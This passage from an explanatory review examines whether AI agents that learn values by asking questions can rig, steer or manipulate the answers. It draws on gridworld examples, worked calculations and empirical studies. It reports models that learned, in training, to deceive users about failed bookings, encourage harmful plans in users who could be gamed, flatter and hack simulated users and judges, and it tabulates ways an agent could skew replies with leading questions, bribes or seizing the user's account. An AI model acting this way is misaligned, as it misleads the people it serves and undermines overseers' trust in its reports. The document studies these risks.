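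When the parents' answers are independent, the process is unriggable, and the agent asks the father because he is closer. He is as likely as the mother to say "banker", so asking him only saves two turns. But the parents disagree in half the cases, and the agent then pursues the wrong career and scores −0.3. It averages 5.2 in the other half, so its overall true value is 2.45. When the parents always agree, asking the closer one does no harm, and the two agents behave identically.

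Once the rewards, distances and learning rule are fixed, anyone can calculate the best policies by hand. The 1000 runs confirm that Q-learning finds them, though slowly in the independent case. The runs also provide evidence that an agent can learn to avoid questions without reasoning about its parents. When both parents always say "doctor", asking repeatedly leads to low rewards, so the agent's estimates of the value of asking fall.

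How bad the standard agent looks also depends on treating the mother's answer as the true one. If the father's answer were true instead, the standard agent's true value in the independent case would be 5.2, and the agent that asks the mother would get only 2.25. Nothing in the setup makes the mother the better authority, so the example shows how much value an agent can lose by asking the wrong parent, but not which parent that is. The case where the agent avoids the question is stronger evidence, because the parents agree there and the agent does badly whichever parent's answer counts as true.

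By contrast, the case where the parents are known to disagree makes the standard agent look better than it is. The agent asks the mother because her answer leads to the higher reward, and her answer also happens to be the true one. If the mother would say "doctor" and the father "banker", the agent would ask the father and take the money. It would expect a value of 9.7, but the true value would be −0.3, compared with 0.9 for the uninfluenceable agent. Armstrong and colleagues don't report this case.

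The simulated parents have fixed answers, and the agent can only decide whether to ask and which parent to ask. It can't choose its words, put pressure on anyone or change what a parent wants, so the gridworld isn't evidence of how often real agents would do these things.

### Disagreements and limits

One commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* agrees with the paper's aim but thinks its mathematical approach is probably a dead end. Suppose an agent is certain from the start that the correct reward function measures how much its teacher smiles. Nothing it does will change that certainty, so its learning process is both unriggable and uninfluenceable. But the agent still has a strong incentive to drug the teacher so that she smiles.

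Armstrong and colleagues say they assess whether a learning process is bad, not whether the resulting reward function or behavior is. As the smiling agent shows, a well-behaved learning process doesn't necessarily protect people from manipulation in general. Uninfluenceability removes an agent's motive to manipulate a person in order to change which values it learns, but the values it has learned may still give it other reasons to manipulate her.

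The commenter would like a model that separates the teacher's mind from the rest of the environment. A 2019 framework by Everitt and Hutter partly does this. Armstrong describes it as dividing the agent's observations into data, which inform the agent about the user's reward function, and states, which the reward function scores. He finds that this framework can be translated into the 2020 paper's, with the user's true reward function becoming part of the environment. The conditions don't make that separation, so a teacher's smile can count as something to learn from or something to maximise.

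The same commenter objects that the paper starts with conditions on the agent's beliefs rather than possible changes to the real environment. If people's answers can in fact be influenced, an agent whose beliefs rule this out must believe something strange, and may behave dangerously or wastefully. The chess agent that believes in a reactive coin is an example. On this view, designers should first try to prevent the agent from influencing the source of the answers, and adjust its beliefs only where that fails.

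Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that if people can modify a learning process while the agent is running, it will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want an unriggable process therefore have to settle a great deal in advance, but the main reason to keep a person in the loop is to correct mistakes nobody foresaw. Even a rule as simple as "ask a parent" needs definitions of "parent" and "asking" that the agent can't exploit. Armstrong and colleagues don't attempt these definitions, and they leave open whether some compromise could be almost unriggable but easier to specify and correct.

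An agent that finishes learning before it acts can't steer what it learns. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models such an agent, which optimises a proxy reward function inferred from a fixed set of choices. But this agent can't ask anything. An agent can learn from questions to its users only if it mixes learning with acting, according to an article on Arbital, an online reference site.

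Real people's values, unlike those of the parents in the gridworld, can change while an agent is serving them, so fixing the target in advance also raises the question of what should happen when they do. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models a person whose reward function depends on a "cognitive state" that the AI can affect. In its main example, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. In his natural state he never wants to see them, and showing him one scores −100. Once he believes in them, he always wants to see more, and each one scores 100. If the AI stops showing them, he returns to his natural state.

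An AI that scores each step by what Bob wants at the time will turn him into a conspiracy theorist, provided it expects to interact with him for more than two steps, because the later gains outweigh the initial loss. The AI could instead score every step by what Bob wanted at the start. It can't affect those starting values, so learning about them could satisfy the uninfluenceability condition. If Bob starts in his natural state, the AI leaves him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories forever, because stopping would let him lose interest. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences an AI should serve, and find that each either encourages some undesirable influence or is so cautious that the AI should do nothing in many situations.

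## Can the agent get the answer it wants by choosing whom, when and how it asks?

The agent in the gridworld could ask one parent, the other, or neither. An agent that talks to people in ordinary language has many more ways to affect what they tell it.

Suppose an agent buys food for a woman who cares most about either saving money or farm animal welfare, and it considers the two equally likely. It is good at finding bargains, but the local shops stock little high-welfare food, so it will score higher if the correct answer is "saving money".

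### Ways to move an answer

In a footnote to his 2015 paper, Armstrong lists ways an agent that learns its values by asking could manipulate the answers. The table applies his list to the shopping agent.

| Lever | What the shopping agent could do | Why the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Respondent | Ask her thrifty husband instead of her | He answers truthfully, but his values aren't hers |
| Timing | Ask when she is tired and has just paid the rent | Money is on her mind, and she doesn't think for long |
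| Ambiguous wording | Ask if she wants "good value", which it takes to mean a low price | She answers one question and the agent records an answer to another |
| Leading question | "You want to keep the bills down, don't you?" | Agreeing takes less effort than objecting |
| Chosen hypothetical | Ask if she would pay $50 for a box of eggs to help one hen | She rejects an extreme case, and the agent generalises from it |
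| Bribe or threat | Offer her a gift card for saying "saving money" | She says it to get the card, whatever she values |
| Seizing the channel | Send "saving money" from her account | She hasn't answered at all |

Armstrong uses the trolley problem as an example of a chosen hypothetical. In one case, you can pull a lever to divert a runaway train away from several people, but it will then crush one person. In the other, you can stop the train only by pushing someone in front of it. Both cases sacrifice one person to save several, but people tend to be more willing to pull the lever. An agent that would score higher if it could sacrifice a few people for many could ask only about the lever and generalise from the "yes". The answer would be sincere, and nothing in the question's wording would look suspicious. Asking about both cases would show that neither answer generalises so easily.

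A more capable agent can use methods further down the table. *Proper value learning through indifference* predicts that a weaker agent would use social manipulation and leading questions. A very powerful one could threaten people, or replace them with constructs that meet its program's definition of "human" and give the answers it wants.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *User manipulation* argues that an agent has an incentive to manipulate its users by default, even if no designer gives it one. An agent that takes instructions expects more success after an easy one, so it scores plans higher if they lead the user to give an easy instruction, unless its designers have done something to prevent this. The same incentive applies whenever the agent interacts with a person, including when it asks questions. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* lists querying the user without manipulating her among the open problems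 for an AI that carries out limited orders.

### A neutral question and a leading one

Yudkowsky's "by default" allows exceptions, and the shopping example shows what an exception depends on. Suppose saving money scores 3 if the woman cares most about that, buying high-welfare food scores 1 if she cares most about animals, and serving the wrong value scores 0. The agent can ask a neutral question, "Is saving money what matters most to you?", or the leading question from the table.

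Imagine 200 such women, 100 who care most about money and 100 who care most about animals. The neutral question gets a "yes" from 90 of the first group and 10 of the second. The leading question gets a "yes" from 95 of the first group and 60 of the second.

An agent with a correct response model knows that 155 women say "yes" to the leading question and that only 95 of them mean it, so a "yes" makes it 61% confident that money matters most. It still does best to save money after a "yes" and to buy high-welfare food after a "no". It then scores 3 with 95 women and 1 with the 40 animal lovers who say "no", for an average of 325/200 = 1.625. After the neutral question, it scores 3 with 90 women and 1 with another 90, for an average of 1.8. Without asking, it would save money for everyone and average 1.5. The neutral question gives the highest average, so the agent asks it.

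A face-value updater believes every answer. It expects to score 3 after a "yes" and 1 after a "no", so it calculates an expected score of (155 × 3 + 45 × 1)/200 = 2.55 for the leading question and 2.0 for the neutral one. It therefore asks the leading question.

| What the agent does | Women who say "yes" | True worth | Worth to a face-value updater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks nothing | – | 1.5 | 1.5 |
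| Asks the neutral question | 100 of 200 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Asks the leading question | 155 of 200 | 1.625 | 2.55 |
| Pays her to say "yes" | 200 of 200 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

Both agents have the same abilities, scores and knowledge of how women reply, and they do the same shopping after each answer. Only the update rule differs, so the motive to ask leading questions must come from that rule. If q is the chance of a "yes", the face-value updater values a question at 1 + 2q points, which depends on how often she says "yes" but not on whether she means it. It would give up to 0.55 points to ask the leading question instead of the neutral one, and up to 1 point to replace the neutral question with a bribe.

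The agent with the response model also chooses when and how to ask, but it does so to get accurate answers. If women answer correctly 95% of the time when they are rested, a neutral question asked then is worth 1.9, so the agent will wait if it loses less than 0.1 by waiting. The face-value updater has no reason to wait, because half the women say "yes" whether they are rested or not.

This is the distinction between riggable and unriggable learning processes from the last section. After a leading question, the agent with the response model is still 50% confident in "money" on average, while the face-value updater is 77.5% confident. As in the earlier examples, the response model prevents rigging only if the woman's values were fixed before the question.

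### When the response model is wrong

Suppose the agent underestimates how readily people go along with a leading question, and believes that only 10 of the animal lovers, rather than 60, will say "yes" to it. It then values the leading question at 1.875, slightly more than the neutral one, and asks it. The agent does this because it thinks the leading question gets more accurate answers, not because it is trying to steer anyone, but it serves the woman as badly as the face-value updater would.

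An observer could catch this mistake, because the agent expects a "yes" 52.5% of the time and gets one 77.5% of the time. An agent that tracks its forecasts could correct its model, but it would need many conversations. If it asks a question only once, it has no rate of "yes" answers to compare with its forecast.

The problem is worse if the agent predicts answers with one model and learns from them with another. Suppose it knows that 155 of the 200 women will say "yes", but its update rule treats every answer as 90% reliable. It will value the leading question at 2.295 and the neutral one at 1.8, so it has a motive to steer even though it allows for some error in the answers. Face-value updating is the extreme case of this mismatch. A designer should therefore check that the agent uses the same response model to plan its questions and to interpret the replies.

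Choosing among many wordings makes any error in the model more dangerous. If the agent compares a thousand questions, it has probably overestimated the value of the one it ranks highest. A commenter on Arbital's page has a similar worry about an AI that predicts what its user would approve. Optimisation could find the rare proposal that she would approve by mistake.

Response models in current use are simple. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training language models, people compare pairs of responses and developers fit a reward function to their choices. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benade and Procaccia, 2026) describes this fit as using a random utility model, which usually treats a choice as the person's real preference plus random error. If people consistently prefer responses that agree with them, the error is systematic, and the fitted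 function will reward agreement as though they valued it.

Even honest answers to neutral questions can be weak evidence. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) reports that a model given transcripts of people's hour-long interviews with a language model predicted their decisions in value-laden dilemmas no better than a model that knew nothing about them. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) found that as few as two of a person's choices predicted her preferences as well as her written instructions did, yet people often picked the less accurate method to convey what they wanted. An agent should allow for the limits of honest answers as well as the effects of its own wording.

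The problem takes another form when researchers train agents on simulated users, because the simulated user is the response model. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) compared simulators of different sizes that had the same information about what the user wanted. In eight ambiguous cases checked by hand, a model with 7 billion parameters gave replies consistent with that information every time, and one with 3 billion did so once. The agent trained with the smaller simulator more often failed to ask about ambiguous requests. During training, it had received little reward for a useful question when the simulated user gave the wrong answer.

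### When the agent can choose its model, or leave questions out

*Proper value learning through indifference* warns that an agent that can modify itself could adjust how it updates its values, so as to move them in the direction it prefers. It adds that programmers would find this hard to detect, since the agent may understand the updating process better than they do.

Whether an agent gains by changing its response model depends on which model it uses to judge the result. Suppose the shopping agent has a correct response model and considers replacing it with face-value updating. If it judges its future shopping by its present model, the leading question is still worth 1.625, so the change gains it nothing. If it judges by its future model instead, the change raises the value of asking from 1.8 to 2.55. A model that treats any reply, or none, as proof that she cares about money would raise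 it to 3. A correct response model is therefore no protection if the agent can replace it and use the replacement to judge what is correct.

Even the order in which the agent processes evidence can change the answer it gets. Suppose the woman has sent four messages about food, two that favor money and two that favor animals, and each one triples the odds in its direction. Together they leave the agent at even odds. But if it reads the two about money first and stops once it is 90% confident, it reaches odds of nine to one for money and never opens the others. An agent that updates properly can't gain this way, because if it knows enough about the messages to put them in a favorable order, it already has to take account of what they contain.

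Not asking can work in the same way. By the formula above, a face-value updater prefers not to ask if q, the chance of a "yes", is below 25%, because 1 + 2q is then less than 1.5. This is the same avoidance as in Cake or Death.

An agent can also ask about only half of a trade-off. Suppose it asks the woman "Do you like saving money?" and never mentions animals. Perhaps 95 in 100 women would say "yes", whichever of the two they care about more. The question and answer are both honest, but asking is worth no more than staying silent, because the answer doesn't separate the women who would put animals first from those who wouldn't. A face-value updater would credit this question with 2.9, more than it would credit the leading question.

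Omissions are harder to spot than leading questions. Someone who reads the transcript can object to "don't you?", but to notice a missing question she has to think of it herself. An agent may also omit questions without any motive to steer. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) uses simulation to study how a language model's preferences about what is worth finding out shape the information it collects. The simulation leaves out the wording of questions and replies, and the model that asks also judges which information matters, whereas in the shopping example the woman should have some say in that.

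### Models that learn to influence their ratings

The shopping agent calculates what each question is worth. Language models don't usually do this, but training can have a similar effect by reinforcing whatever behavior earned a high rating. If developers count a thumbs-up as success however the model got it, the training process itself doesn't correct for the model's influence on the feedback.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of such training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, talk to users simulated by other language models. They repeatedly trained it to produce more replies like those that got a thumbs-up and fewer like those that got a thumbs-down.

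Within a few rounds, the model learned harmful ways to please users. In therapy-like conversations, it encouraged people tempted by drugs or violence. When users asked for advice on whether to try something harmful, it left out the drawbacks, and more of them went ahead. In a booking task where the model's tool always failed and users couldn't see this, it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

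Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The others gave sensible feedback. The model learned to recognize the gameable users from descriptions of their character and past behavior, encouraged their harmful plans, and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

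They also tried to prevent the behavior. Mixing in ordinary safety training helped little, even when it made up three quarters of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some tasks, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to manipulate users by talking them out of booking. This is a reason for caution about a more encouraging result in *OdysSim* (2026), where a model trained to imitate human behavior learned to write for the automated judges that scored it. A penalty cut the rate of detected cases from about 20–25% to nearly zero, but this could also mean that the remaining cases are harder to detect.

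Williams and colleagues simulated the users in their experiments and wrote the prompts that made those users easy to influence. They admit that the advice task was unrealistic. The experiments therefore show that training finds such weaknesses when they exist, but not how common they are among real users. For evidence about people, Williams and colleagues cite a study from the same year by Wen and colleagues, which found that RLHF can lead models to mislead human raters about whether answers to factual and coding questions are correct.

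In the 2% experiment, the model could identify the gameable users. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when it can't. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to give emotional support to simulated users, and based the reward on the user's emotional state at the end of the conversation. Some users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. Zhang and colleagues varied the share of these validation-seekers from 0 to 50%, then tested the model on 1,000 Reddit posts by people asking if they were in the wrong. The Reddit community had judged half of these posters to be at fault.

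The original model sided with 34% of the people at fault. Training without validation-seekers left this figure almost unchanged, but each 10-percentage-point increase in their share raised it by 3 to 4 points. The model could still tell who was at fault as well as before, but it had become more willing to take anyone's side. Asking for honesty gave no measurable protection. Among people at fault who asked the model to tell them directly if they were wrong, the rate at which the model sided with them rose by 11 points, compared with 13 points among those who made no such request.

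Zhang and colleagues also trained versions of the model with the user's goal stated in words. As in the 2% experiment, these models mostly targeted their flattery at validation-seekers. They sided with those users at least 96% of the time, whether or not the users were at fault, and were stricter with everyone else than the original model had been. A model could also learn a user's goal by asking. If the reward is the user's satisfaction, a question such as "Do you want support or an honest opinion?" might only make the flattery more precise. Zhang and colleagues didn't test a model that asks.

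Their model pleased its users rather than changing what they said they valued, so this is weaker evidence of steering than the booking task. It also comes from one kind of conversation, mostly one model and one family of simulated users. They also checked six publicly released models that other groups had trained for empathy. Five of them sided more often than the models they were built from with people who were at fault and had asked for honesty. However, the six models differ from their originals in many ways besides the users they trained on.

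Companies optimise chat models on the reactions of real users. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes nine months of improving a model for social engagement on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. One version's scores from the automated reward model rose sharply while real engagement fell, and the paper lists better detection of such failures as an unsolved problem. The paper doesn't report manipulation of users.

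Experiments with simulated users may also miss how people and models influence each other during a conversation. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that real people and the model reinforced each other's sycophancy. Simulated users were sycophantic almost from the start, and the model became less sycophantic in response.

### Steering through clarifying questions

As of late 2026, there seems to be no published study in which a trained agent used clarifying questions to steer someone's stated values. The nearest cases involve questions asked for another purpose, or agents that learned to exploit a simulated user.

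Two of the model's tactics in the booking task were questions. After the tool had failed, the model would sometimes ask something like "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" The user hadn't doubted that she wanted to go, and the question served to make her give up a booking the model couldn't deliver. This is close to what Yudkowsky predicts, since a user who no longer wants to travel gives the model an easier instruction to follow. At other times, the model acted as if it hadn't yet tried to book and asked the user for more information, which looked like clarification but delayed the bad news. Williams and colleagues report both tactics as ways of avoiding negative feedback, but they didn't measure whether the questions changed what users wanted.

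Agents trained to ask questions have found other shortcuts. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for questions whose answers made the user's true goal more predictable. They report that if the simulated user reveals the goal even in reply to a generic question, the model tends to exploit this instead of learning to ask good questions. They therefore trained it with a stricter simulated user, who gave out information only when the question was specific and relevant. The shortcut gave the model the true answer too easily. Steering the user toward a false answer would have lowered the model's reward, which depended on the user's recorded goal.

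Other researchers describe similar shortcuts:

- *LOGIGEN* (2026) warns of "user-simulator hacking", in which an agent learns phrasings that draw extra hints or more favorable replies from a simulated user. An agent trained with a more predictable simulated user earned higher rewards but became worse at the real task.
- *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) reports a manual check of 200 successful runs in games and service tasks. In three of them, the agent had benefited from a fault in the simulation, such as a simulated user who gave away the secret city when asked.
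- *InfoPO* (2026) describes a test for "open-question reward hacking", in which a model would ask broad questions because long replies earn it more reward, even if they contain nothing it needs.
- *Doctor-R1* (2025) describes a model that learned to question simulated patients. Early in training, it sometimes repeated sympathetic remarks to raise its empathy score while conveying little information.

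These agents learned which words got a favorable response from whoever was answering or scoring them. A steering agent would need the same skill, but none of these agents had a reason to use it on a person's values.

The usual experiments couldn't reveal steering anyway, because they fix what the user wants in advance, as the tests of REVOIR do. For example, the simulated user in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) answers from a fixed profile. *Is That Clear?* (2026) has real participants but uses questions prepared by the researchers, so it can show how questions affect people, not which questions an agent would learn to ask.

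An experiment on steering would have to record what people want before the agent says anything, let the wording of its questions affect their answers, and reward the agent according to those answers instead of the preferences recorded at the start. One group of agents could take the answers at face value, and another could use a response model fitted to how people reply. If the argument from the shopping example is right, only the first group should learn to ask leading questions.

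## Does being asked change people's values or how closely they check?

Even a fair question from an agent with no stake in the answer may change what the person wants. It may also make her less likely to notice the agent's later mistakes.

### Working out an answer on the spot

In the last section's shopping example, the woman already cared most about either money or farm animals and only had to say which. But people may work out some of their preferences when someone asks. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* describes one account of how this happens, in which people have little direct access to the causes of their choices, so they infer what they like from what they have done, much as they would judge a stranger. In one experiment it cites, people picked their favorite jam in a taste test, experimenters secretly switched the jams, and the participants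 then justified a choice they hadn't made.

Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, give the example of a shopper who remembers buying a certain shampoo and concludes that she likes it, having forgotten that she was in a rush or that the shampoo was on offer.

If people build their answers this way, whatever a question brings to mind could affect the result. *The mere-measurement effect of patient-reported outcomes* (Long, Huberts and colleagues, 2025) includes a study in which the context of a questionnaire changed how people rated the impact of an illness. Long and colleagues also wanted to compare positively and negatively worded questions, but found too few studies. Researchers disagree about how far irrelevant details can change a preference. Alós-Ferrer and Granic cite work by Ariely and colleagues (2003) in support of such effects, and papers from 2012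 and 2014 against them.

If someone had no settled preference before the agent asked, there is no earlier value for even a good response model to recover.

### What people do after a question

Psychologists have measured whether questions change behavior by asking one group, for instance, whether they intend to get vaccinated, then comparing what they do later with what an unasked group does. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) pooled 116 such tests and found an average effect of d = 0.24, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. This means the average person who answered would score higher than about 59% of those who didn't. The effect was larger for socially desirable behavior, for easy behavior and among students.

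Stricter evidence points to a smaller effect. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) pooled 43 randomised trials with about 104,000 people and found an effect size of 0.06. It also found signs that studies without an effect had gone unpublished. In six trials, the researchers had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only favorable results. The effect in those trials was −0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.04), compared with 0.09 in the other 37. The largest trial sent a questionnaire to half of nearly 40,000 people before they were due for bowel cancer screening and found no effect.

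Miles and colleagues still think the effect is real, because it was 0.07 in the trials with the lowest risk of bias. Some behaviors may be easier to change. The effect was 0.50 in two studies of flossing, though they had only 157 participants in total.

The newer review by Long and colleagues finds a larger effect. Across 13 interventions with patients, those who had answered questions were 17% more likely to show the behavior or perception being studied. But the smaller estimate seems safer, because these interventions come from only seven articles, whose results varied more than chance would explain, and the review doesn't include the two largest preregistered trials that Miles and colleagues found.

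These studies mostly measure behavior, which can change when values don't. Someone may floss more because a question reminded her to, with no change in what she values. The effect matters most for an agent that asks a question and then watches what the person does, because it could mistake the effect of its question for something she wanted all along. On the current evidence, that mistake would usually be small.

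### Does choosing change what people like?

Clarifying questions often ask people to choose between options, and researchers have separately studied whether choosing changes what people like. In a design that Brehm introduced in 1956, people rate some items, choose between two of them, and then rate them all again. They usually rate the chosen item higher the second time and the rejected one lower.

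Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that this can happen without any change in preference. Suppose a woman rates holidays in Greece and Spain 6 out of 10 each, but her ratings are imprecise, and her true preference is 7 for Greece and 5 for Spain. She will probably choose Greece, and she may well rate them 7 and 5 the next time. Her choice revealed a preference the first ratings had missed. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, replied that the mathematical proof behind this criticism was wrong, though part of it could be saved. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, accepted the criticism and complained that researchers were still using the old design.

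*Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) then pooled 43 studies (2,191 participants) that had corrected the flaw, and found an effect of d = 0.40 with no sign of publication bias.

Alós-Ferrer and Granic found no effect of earlier choices on later ones in a large preregistered experiment with real money. They first offered each participant a choice between lottery a and a second lottery, which they randomly made either obviously better or obviously worse. Participants who wanted more money therefore chose or rejected lottery a regardless of their tastes. Participants then chose between lottery a and a new lottery, b, neither of which was clearly better. Those who had chosen lottery a earlier picked it about as often as those who had rejected it.

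The two results are compatible. The lottery experiment tested choices with an obvious right answer, and its designers say that choices involving a real trade-off might work differently. *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* reports another experiment that found no effect, in which participants compared the items directly. Asking whether money or animals matter more involves a trade-off, so the positive evidence is more relevant to value learning. But much of that evidence comes from how people rate things like faces and holiday destinations, and they may hold those preferences less firmly than their values.

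An agent can also influence people by recording an answer wrongly and reading it back. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, a study of memory, researchers secretly altered some participants' answers. When participants didn't notice a change, their later answer moved toward the altered version 68% of the time. They changed only 19% of the answers that researchers had left alone. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect, since people are more likely to miss a change to an answer they were unsure of. An agent that says "you told me price matters most" should still make sure the person said so, because they may come to agree even if they didn't.

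### Checking less after answering

The clearest evidence that clarifying questions have a side effect concerns how closely people check. *Is That Clear?* gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, from a set of six that included buying earbuds, renting an apartment and planning a trip to New York. Half got the assistant's recommendation straight away, and the other half first answered two questions about their preferences.

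Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a firm requirement with an open preference. A smart lock, for example, had to be installed within a week, and the buyer could either fit it herself or have someone else do it. Everyone received one recommendation that met all the requirements and two that each broke one. For people who answered questions, one broken requirement was in a part the assistant had asked about, and the other was in the part it hadn't. The recommendations always followed people's stated preferences. Someone who wanted to fit the lock herself might get a plan for doing so with a bracket that took two weeks to arrive.

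People could find each error by comparing the recommendation with the requirements, which stayed on the screen. They could accept the recommendation unchanged or mark parts for revision.

| | No questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing the recommendation | 80.7 s | 55.0 s |
| Time spent on the evaluation page | 81.0 s | 60.4 s |
| Accepted unchanged, all recommendations | 46% | 60% |
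| Accepted unchanged, correct ones | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted unchanged, ones with an error | 39% | 52% |
| Named the error in a request for changes | 38% | 30% |
| "The assistant understood" what mattered (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

The effect sizes are d = −0.54 for review time, −0.42 for evaluation time and 0.38 for acceptance overall. The difference in how often people named the error could be due to chance, as could a similar difference in how often they later said they had noticed it (50% without questions and 40% with them). General trust in the assistant didn't differ significantly, so the questions seem to have reassured people about this particular task.

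People who answered the assistant's questions accepted 60% of the recommendations with an error in a part they had discussed, and 43% of those with an error elsewhere. People who answered no questions accepted 39% of recommendations with errors, so most of the extra acceptance was on matters the assistant had asked about. People also named errors on those matters less often, in 23% of cases compared with 37%.

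Part of the increase in acceptance was reasonable. When the assistant did not ask questions, it picked one of the two options in each part at random, so people had more reason to ask for a change. Requests for changes based on preference fell from 19% to 11% when the assistant asked first. People who answered questions were more likely to accept both correct and faulty recommendations, but they distinguished between the two about as well as people who were not asked. They accepted correct recommendations 24 percentage points more often than faulty ones, compared with 22 points for the other group.

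The design can't separate two explanations for the difference between discussed and undiscussed parts. People may have considered the installation settled because they had talked about it. Or they may have looked less closely at the installation paragraph because it matched their choice, while the undiscussed paragraph followed a random option. An experiment could separate these explanations by asking about a part and then ignoring the answer, or by matching a preference that people had stated earlier in some other way.

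The main differences in acceptance have p-values between about 0.02 and 0.04, so they need replication. Participants didn't have to live with the lock or the apartment, and every error was a broken requirement. The researchers chose that type of error after a 21-person pilot study in which six people spotted a broken requirement but only one spotted a false statement about a product. People using a real assistant may therefore miss even more errors.

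### Relying on questions and correction together

An agent that asks people about their values also relies on them to object when it has misunderstood. If answering questions makes people less likely to object, the agent can't treat the benefits of asking and of later correction as independent and add them together.

The figures above give a rough idea of the trade-off. Suppose a fraction r of an agent's recommendations contain an error when it doesn't ask, and people accept 39% of those. Asking reduces the fraction to r′, but people then accept 52%. Fewer errors get through only if

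0.52 × r′ < 0.39 × r

so asking has to prevent more than a quarter of the errors. If the remaining errors are all in the parts it asked about, where people accept 60%, it has to prevent more than 35%. A question may easily do that for the preference it asks about, but not for the requirements around it. The shopping agent could learn that the woman puts animals first and then buy high-welfare food that contains nuts, to which she is allergic.

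The calculation is pessimistic, because some of the people who asked for changes had not found the error. If an error counts as caught only when someone named it, the required reduction is about 11%, but that figure depends on a difference that could be due to chance.

Acceptance rose by 13 points even when the recommendation was wrong, so a designer who measures success by how often people accept the result would miss the problem. *Is That Clear?* suggests that assistants should check their own work most carefully in the parts they asked about, and perhaps prompt people to compare the result with their requirements. Both would take effort, and the experiment didn't test either.

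### Whose values count when they change?

Suppose a question does change what someone values. Carroll and colleagues write the total score of an AI's behavior as

U = Σ_t R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

At each step t, the AI takes action a_t in situation s_t, which leads to situation s_{t+1}. R_θ is the score a person in cognitive state θ (her preferences, beliefs and emotions) would give that step. The designer has to decide which θ to use for each step. Carroll and colleagues call a case "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is best under every θ the person could reach.

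A small change makes the shopping example ambiguous. The woman puts money first and has never thought about farm animals. If the agent asks her a neutral question about them, she will think it over and put animals first from then on. As before, cheap food scores 3 if money matters most to her, high-welfare food scores 1 if animals do, and food that doesn't match her priority scores 0.

| Whose values count | Don't ask, buy cheap food | Ask, then buy high-welfare food | Ask, then buy cheap food |
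|---|---|---|---|
| Hers before the question | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Hers at the end | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Hers on reflection, if she would put animals first | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the values she held before the question are the ones that count, the agent gains nothing by asking, and if it has asked, it should ignore her answer. That gives her some protection from influence, but it also prevents her from changing her mind, the same lock-in that kept Bob a conspiracy theorist. Nor does it rule out influence. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An AI that serves his initial values will push him to become a poet and keep him one, however unhappy he becomes.

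If the agent is scored on her values at the end, it avoids the question because asking would leave her with values that are harder to satisfy. But it would want to ask a question that moved someone's values from animals to money, since that would raise its score from 1 to 3. It could do this without misleading wording if it knew which topics tend to change people's minds and in which direction.

If the values that count are the ones she would endorse on reflection, someone has to work out what those are. An agent that was sure of them could buy the high-welfare food without asking, even while she still put money first. Reflection also consists largely of answering questions, her own or other people's, so their order might affect which values she ends up endorsing.

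Neither the earlier nor the later values should take priority in every case. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget that and order fast food. Her earlier self has a stronger claim than Bob's conspiracy-minded self, because she foresaw the change and said what she wanted done about it. But refusing her now overrides a competent adult's decision about what to eat.

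Another option is to use the values she would have had if the AI had done nothing. This allows for ordinary changes of mind, but it rules out helping her improve her values. It also helps little with a preference she would form only if somebody asked.

Carroll and colleagues propose a cautious rule of their own. An AI may follow a policy π only if every θ the person could reach rates it at least as highly as inaction:

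EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ

EU_θ is the expected total score by the standards of θ, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one that no other passing policy can improve on by one θ without doing worse by another. Suppose the woman would buy a mixed basket if left alone, worth 1 by her earlier values and 0.5 by her later ones. Cheap food is worth 3 by her earlier values and 0 by her later ones, and high-welfare food is worth 0 and 1. Cheap food scores below the mixed basket by her later values, and high-welfare food scores below it by her earlier ones, so both fail and the AI has to leave the shopping to her.

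Carroll and colleagues point out that people help one another acceptably without a general theory of how to help someone whose values change. Later work by some of the same researchers, including the experiments with gameable users, didn't settle whose values should count.

### Discovering a preference or installing one

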